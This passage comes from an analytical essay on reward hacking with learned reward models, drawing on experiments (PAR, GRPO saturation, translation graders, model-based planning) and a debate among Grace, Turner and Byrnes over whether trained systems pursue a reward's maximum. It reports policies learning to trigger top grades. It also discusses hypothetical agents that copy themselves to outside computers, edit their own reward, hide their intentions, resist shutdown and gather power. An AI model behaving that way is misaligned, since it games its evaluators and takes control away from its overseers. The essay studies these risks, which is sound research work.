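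The reward model's predicted preference matched the judge's win rate only up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points. Beyond that, the win rate dropped for the other reward transformations. The sigmoid's slope at a 1.4-point lead is still 0.16, about two thirds of its maximum, so PAR slows the policy's progress into the unreliable range but does not create a maximum where that range begins.

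Fu and colleagues also state a theorem that, among strictly increasing functions with values between 0 and 1, the sigmoid gives the policy's updates the lowest variance. This can't be right, so the evidence for the sigmoid comes from the experiments. The function σ(z − 100) is also strictly increasing with values between 0 and 1, but it is almost zero for ordinary scores, so its updates hardly vary.

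The benefits are smaller for some other models and algorithms. The next table covers training on HH-RLHF, a different collection of comparisons. A2C is a simpler relative of PPO, and GRPO scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt.

| Algorithm and model | Final win rate, raw score | Final win rate, PAR |
|---|---|---|
| A2C, Gemma2-2B | 40% | 74% |
| GRPO, Llama3.1-8B | 52% | 62% |
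| GRPO, Qwen3-4B-Base | 84% | 81% |

On the Llama model, PAR's win rate also fell as its reward-model score rose, but it fell less than with the raw score. A method that learns directly from the comparisons, without a reward model, reached about 74% there. On the Qwen model, neither reward led to sustained reward hacking. The team suspects that this model's earlier training in reasoning made it less sensitive to the form of the reward.

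### When every answer gets the maximum

The missing signal above a ceiling was useful for g, because the designer wanted the search to stop. It becomes a cost when answers can still improve. GRPO makes this easy to see. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and computes, for each answer,

(reward − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

If six of eight answers are correct and the rewards are 1 and 0, each correct answer gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are correct, every difference from the mean is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

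Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, trained two Qwen3 models on 4,300 mathematics problems that the original model had answered correctly all eight times. They averaged the models' scores over eight tests of mathematics, reasoning and instruction following.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Two imaginary zero rewards added to each group | 29.2 | 32.9 |
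| A reward model's score added to the reward | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| Two deliberately wrong answers in each group | 31.5 | 41.2 |

The imaginary zeros lower the group mean, so every correct answer gets a positive signal of the same size. On the larger model, this left the policy worse than before training. The wrong answers that the policy wrote on request worked best because they contained information about what to avoid. Adding a reward model's score also helped, because the score differs between correct answers, but it brings back a learned score that the policy can exploit.

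A bounded reward can still be exploited if bad answers can reach its maximum. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade translations one at a time on a fixed scale. Across seven datasets, it gave the top grade to 28% to 64% of them, despite clear differences in quality. When a smaller model that graded translations in the same way supplied the reward for GRPO, its grades rose close to the maximum early in training. The researchers attribute this to the policy learning how to trigger top grades.

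When Gemini graded all the candidates for a sentence together, the share of top grades fell to between 22% and 40%, and its agreement with the reference rankings rose from 56% to 70% of pairs.

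## Does an AI system trained on such a reward go to its maximum?

Some arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe assume that a system trained on a learned reward would bring about whatever outcome scores highest, however strange. That conclusion depends on five claims, and each could be false:

1. The learned reward has its maximum at an outcome that the designers never intended.
2. Training, or the system itself, searches for high reward.
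3. The search gets as far as that outcome.
4. Nobody corrects the reward or stops the system in time.
5. The outcome is harmful and not merely odd.

High-scoring gibberish and critics that peak at the corners of the action box illustrate the first claim. Most of the dispute is about the other four, but one well-known objection to the first is that learned goals may not have strange maxima.

### Generated faces

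In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) doubts that a goal learned from many examples would be badly wrong. Grace is responding to an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that human values are fragile. For instance, if a list of values leaves out only the dislike of boredom, the best future according to that list might repeat one perfect moment forever.

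Grace answers that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose no longer looks human, but networks that learn from photographs don't leave out noses. Nearly all the portraits on a website of computer-generated faces look normal. Someone who writes down human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose. A network fitted to data makes smaller errors, and more data shrinks them.

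But generating a typical face can give a very different result from finding the image that scores highest as a face, even with a perfect model. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a typical sequence of 100 tosses has about 60 heads, but the single most probable sequence is all heads, which happens about once in 10^22 tries.

Maximizing a learned score produces strange images. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, Byrnes gives the example of pictures that Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka made in 2015 by maximizing the outputs of an image classifier while requiring neighbouring pixels to be similar. Without that constraint, the results look like random static. Byrnes concludes that the optimum of a learned classifier "goes out of distribution into pathological craziness".

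The face generator complicates this reply, because its training also raises a learned score. The website uses a generative adversarial network, in which a second network, the discriminator, scores how real each image looks, and the generator learns to raise that score. The faces come out normal because the discriminator keeps learning too. It trains on the generator's latest images, labelled as fakes, so a strange image that scores well soon stops scoring well. Bukharin and colleagues used a similar method when they retrained a reward model on its own high-scoring failures.

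Optimizing a learned score can therefore give normal results if something keeps correcting the score wherever the optimizer goes. For faces, real photographs provide the correction. There are no real examples to provide it for outcomes better than any that people have achieved, which are the ones developers would most like a powerful system to find.

### Small errors everywhere or large errors somewhere

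Grace also argues that a small difference between an AI system's values and a person's need not be catastrophic, since people's values differ too. This is correct if the difference is small everywhere. John Wentworth, commenting on a summary of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the reason. Suppose the learned reward U′ is always within ε of the true reward U. Let x′ be the input that maximizes U′ and x* the one that maximizes U. Then

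U(x′) ≥ U′(x′) − ε ≥ U′(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε,

so optimizing the learned reward costs at most 2ε.

The leftover slope in g causes an error of at most 0.005 on the designer's examples. If that limit held everywhere, the optimizer would lose at most 0.01. But g outputs 1.5 at (1, 10), which the designer values no more than (1, 0), so the error there is at least 0.5. Without the box, the error can grow without limit.

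Wentworth describes the failures that matter as failures of generalization. In a well-known story, British officials offered a reward for dead snakes. The number of dead snakes was a reasonable measure of success until people began to farm snakes for the reward. Grace's point about more data holds only if the data include the situations an optimizer would create.

### What reward does during training

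In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning will probably not produce "reward optimizers", because during training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting the reward.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens the computations active in those moments, which concern trash and bins. If the robot later works out that the button controls its training, it has no trained tendency to press it. It can also predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of putting trash away, which is a bad result by its current standards.

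Two common counterarguments don't persuade Turner.

- Training selects for agents with high reward. Turner answers that it selects equally for everything that accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training for reward is also training to reach red objects. Evolution likewise selected for reproduction without producing people whose main aim is to have as many descendants as possible.
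- Theorems guarantee that some algorithms find the policy with the highest reward. Turner answers that their conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

The second answer matters for isolated peaks. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-billion response with a very high score, the best policy under the KL penalty almost always produces that response. But a training run that samples a million responses has only a 0.1% chance of sampling it, and the training signal can't strengthen a response that never appears.

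A steady slope is much easier to find. Policy-gradient training makes above-average outputs more likely. The earlier policy draws x2 from a normal distribution and earns 0.05·x2. Without a KL penalty, training raises the policy's mean a little at every step, on average, until the mean reaches the edge of the box. Training takes this policy to the maximum even though the policy consists of a single number and has no representation of reward.

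Turner can therefore be right that trained systems don't seek reward, even if training moves them toward the learned reward's maximum. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". This also doesn't require a goal of scoring well, since a policy can exploit a loophole because training strengthened that behaviour.

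One of Turner's reasons is also weaker for language models. Their pretraining data includes text about rewards and training, so reinforcement learning could strengthen existing reasoning about reward. The essay leaves this case open.

### Systems that plan

In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy without predicting the consequences of its actions. There is more disagreement about systems that compare predicted outcomes before they act. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

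*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) describes how the problem arises in a planner. The agent can't know a plan's actual reward before carrying it out, so it scores the plan with its learned value function. Training keeps this function close to the reward on familiar plans, but the two diverge on unfamiliar ones, which a planner that finds inventive solutions will often consider. The real reward corrects the value function after the agent acts, but that is too late for some plans, such as copying itself to outside computers or editing its own reward function.

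One of Byrnes's examples supports part of Turner's case. Many people avoid an addictive drug even though taking it would be rewarding, because their learned value function assigns it a negative value. Byrnes and Turner agree that an agent may not pursue the reward itself, but Byrnes worries about errors in the learned value function that the agent follows instead.

An agent also doesn't have to look for plans that fool its own evaluator. A person who picks the most promising of three restaurants may overrate one of them, but isn't searching for a restaurant to overrate. An agent that can predict its own errors has a reason to avoid them, just as Turner's robot has a reason to leave the button alone, but this protects it only from errors it can recognize. A planner that relies on g has no sign that the slope in x2 is a mistake, so (1, 10) looks like a better outcome.

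Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested planning against a learned value function on simulated robots. Their planner works in rounds. It proposes sequences of actions, some random and some from a trained policy, and predicts where each sequence leads. A sequence of N actions scores

the predicted rewards for the N steps + γ^N × the value function's estimate at the end.

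The best sequences guide the next round of proposals, and after the last round the robot carries out only the first action, then plans again.

The team added this planner to MR.Q, which normally acts without planning, and removed it from TD-MPC2, which is built around it. Planning helped TD-MPC2 on nearly all the tasks but consistently made MR.Q worse, though the two methods' predictions were about equally accurate. On a task where a two-jointed arm has to swing itself upright, planning lowered MR.Q's score by 107 points.

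Chang and colleagues attribute the damage to overestimation. The planner chose the actions during data collection, but the value function learned from targets based on the trained policy's actions. The planner therefore relied on estimates for actions that training had covered poorly. Scoring each plan with the lowest estimate from several value functions largely solved the problem, and the resulting method beat earlier ones on a collection of more than 50 tasks. The value functions can still share an error, but these robots keep collecting data, which gives training a chance to correct it.

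Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that an AI system can achieve something difficult either by searching for actions that lead to a desired result or by imitating people who know what to do. Byrnes treats today's language models as a separate case, attributing their abilities almost entirely to imitation, which brings ordinary human restraint with it, and expects the danger from systems that rely on search. One reader objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language model training. Byrnes had acknowledged in 2025 that this share was increasing, and that signs of ruthless behaviour were increasing with it.

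### How strong the search is

The amount of search affects the outcome even if the reward stays the same. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a geometric explanation. It treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are, roughly, how often the policy takes each action in each state. In a task with finitely many states and actions, these points fill a region with flat sides, and the average reward is a linear function of the coordinates.

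In a two-dimensional version, let the region be x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and 2x + y ≤ 3, the true reward be x, and the learned reward be x + y. An optimizer starts near (0, 0) and follows the learned reward.

| Point reached | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Near (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), at the sloping side | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 3), the best corner for the learned reward | 3 | 0 |

Both rewards rise at first. Once the optimizer reaches the sloping side, it can raise the learned reward only by moving along that side toward (0, 3), and the true reward falls back to zero as it does. The paper proves that the angle between the optimizer's path and the learned reward's direction can only grow as optimization continues, which makes a fall in the true reward more likely.

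If the designer knows an upper limit on the angle between the learned and true rewards, a stopping rule can end training before the true reward could start to fall. The rule may give up a lot of reward. It also requires an angle that weights all states and actions equally, and that angle can be large even when the two rewards agree in ordinary situations.

The number of candidates is only one part of a search's strength. Chang and colleagues show this with a chain of states in which one of A actions moves the agent forward and every other action ends its chances. If a planner tries m random sequences of n actions, the chance that at least one goes forward at every step is

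1 − (1 − 1/A^n)^m.

With 10 actions and 1,000 sequences, this probability is 63% for three steps but only about one in 10 million for ten steps, even if the planner predicts every consequence perfectly. An agent that followed a correct value function would move forward every time, because the right action has the highest value at each step.

Best-of-n sampling can return only text that the starting model writes at least about once in n attempts. Finding a 2,048-token string of gibberish this way could take around e^20,000 samples. Zhang and colleagues' attackers found such strings with reinforcement learning, because they could follow small improvements in the score step by step. A learned reward that rises along a straight line offers such improvements at every point on the line.

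| Kind of search | What limits it | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient training | The number of steps, and whether the score rises along the way | Robot policies reached their action limits, and the answers of some language models became worse |
| Best of n | How often the starting model writes the output | Answer quality fell at large n |
| Planning | The number of steps ahead and the quality of the proposals | Helped one robot method and harmed another |
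| Exhaustive search | The number of possible inputs | Feasible for one-word answers, where the top words on two reward models were sensible, and for small networks |

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model, such as a reward model, if the system is trained directly on the helper's output, and that the system's computing resources also matter. The risk is lower if the system's goal is largely independent of that output, for example when the helper only inspects the system's internal workings.

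None of these experiments tests the case that worries Byrnes most, a system that makes long plans in the real world and scores them with a learned function. Chang and colleagues note that robot planners often look only about three steps ahead.

### From strange outcomes to dangerous ones

A system can also reach a strange maximum without causing a catastrophe if people step in. Developers currently watch what an agent does, turn it off if necessary, change the reward and train again. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent plans well enough to treat the developers' intervention as an obstacle and hide its intentions.

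Grace doubts that useful systems need to become such planners. A system made of many simple rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north", could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to do it. Users who can't specify their goals exactly would have a reason to prefer it over a system that maximizes a slightly wrong goal. Byrnes answers that people work on reinforcement learning and search because they want inventive long-term plans, and will keep working until they get them. Grace's objection therefore applies better to routine tasks than to unsolved problems.

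The goal's time span matters too. Grace points out that a player who cares only about winning the current timed chess game shouldn't spend the game gathering resources to get better at chess.

Finally, the outcome has to be harmful. Gibberish that outscores a good story is useless, but it doesn't hurt anyone. Byrnes argues for greater harm on the grounds that a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it prevents its own shutdown, copies itself and gathers power. Philosophers call this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes a version strong enough to show that AI systems would disempower humanity.

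The harm from a reward that rises forever along some direction depends on what that direction represents, so the rise alone doesn't settle this question. If x2 in g is the brightness of a screen, an optimizer that pushes it to the limit wastes a little electricity. If x2 is how much money or computing power the system controls, the same slope of 0.05 rewards the system for taking more.
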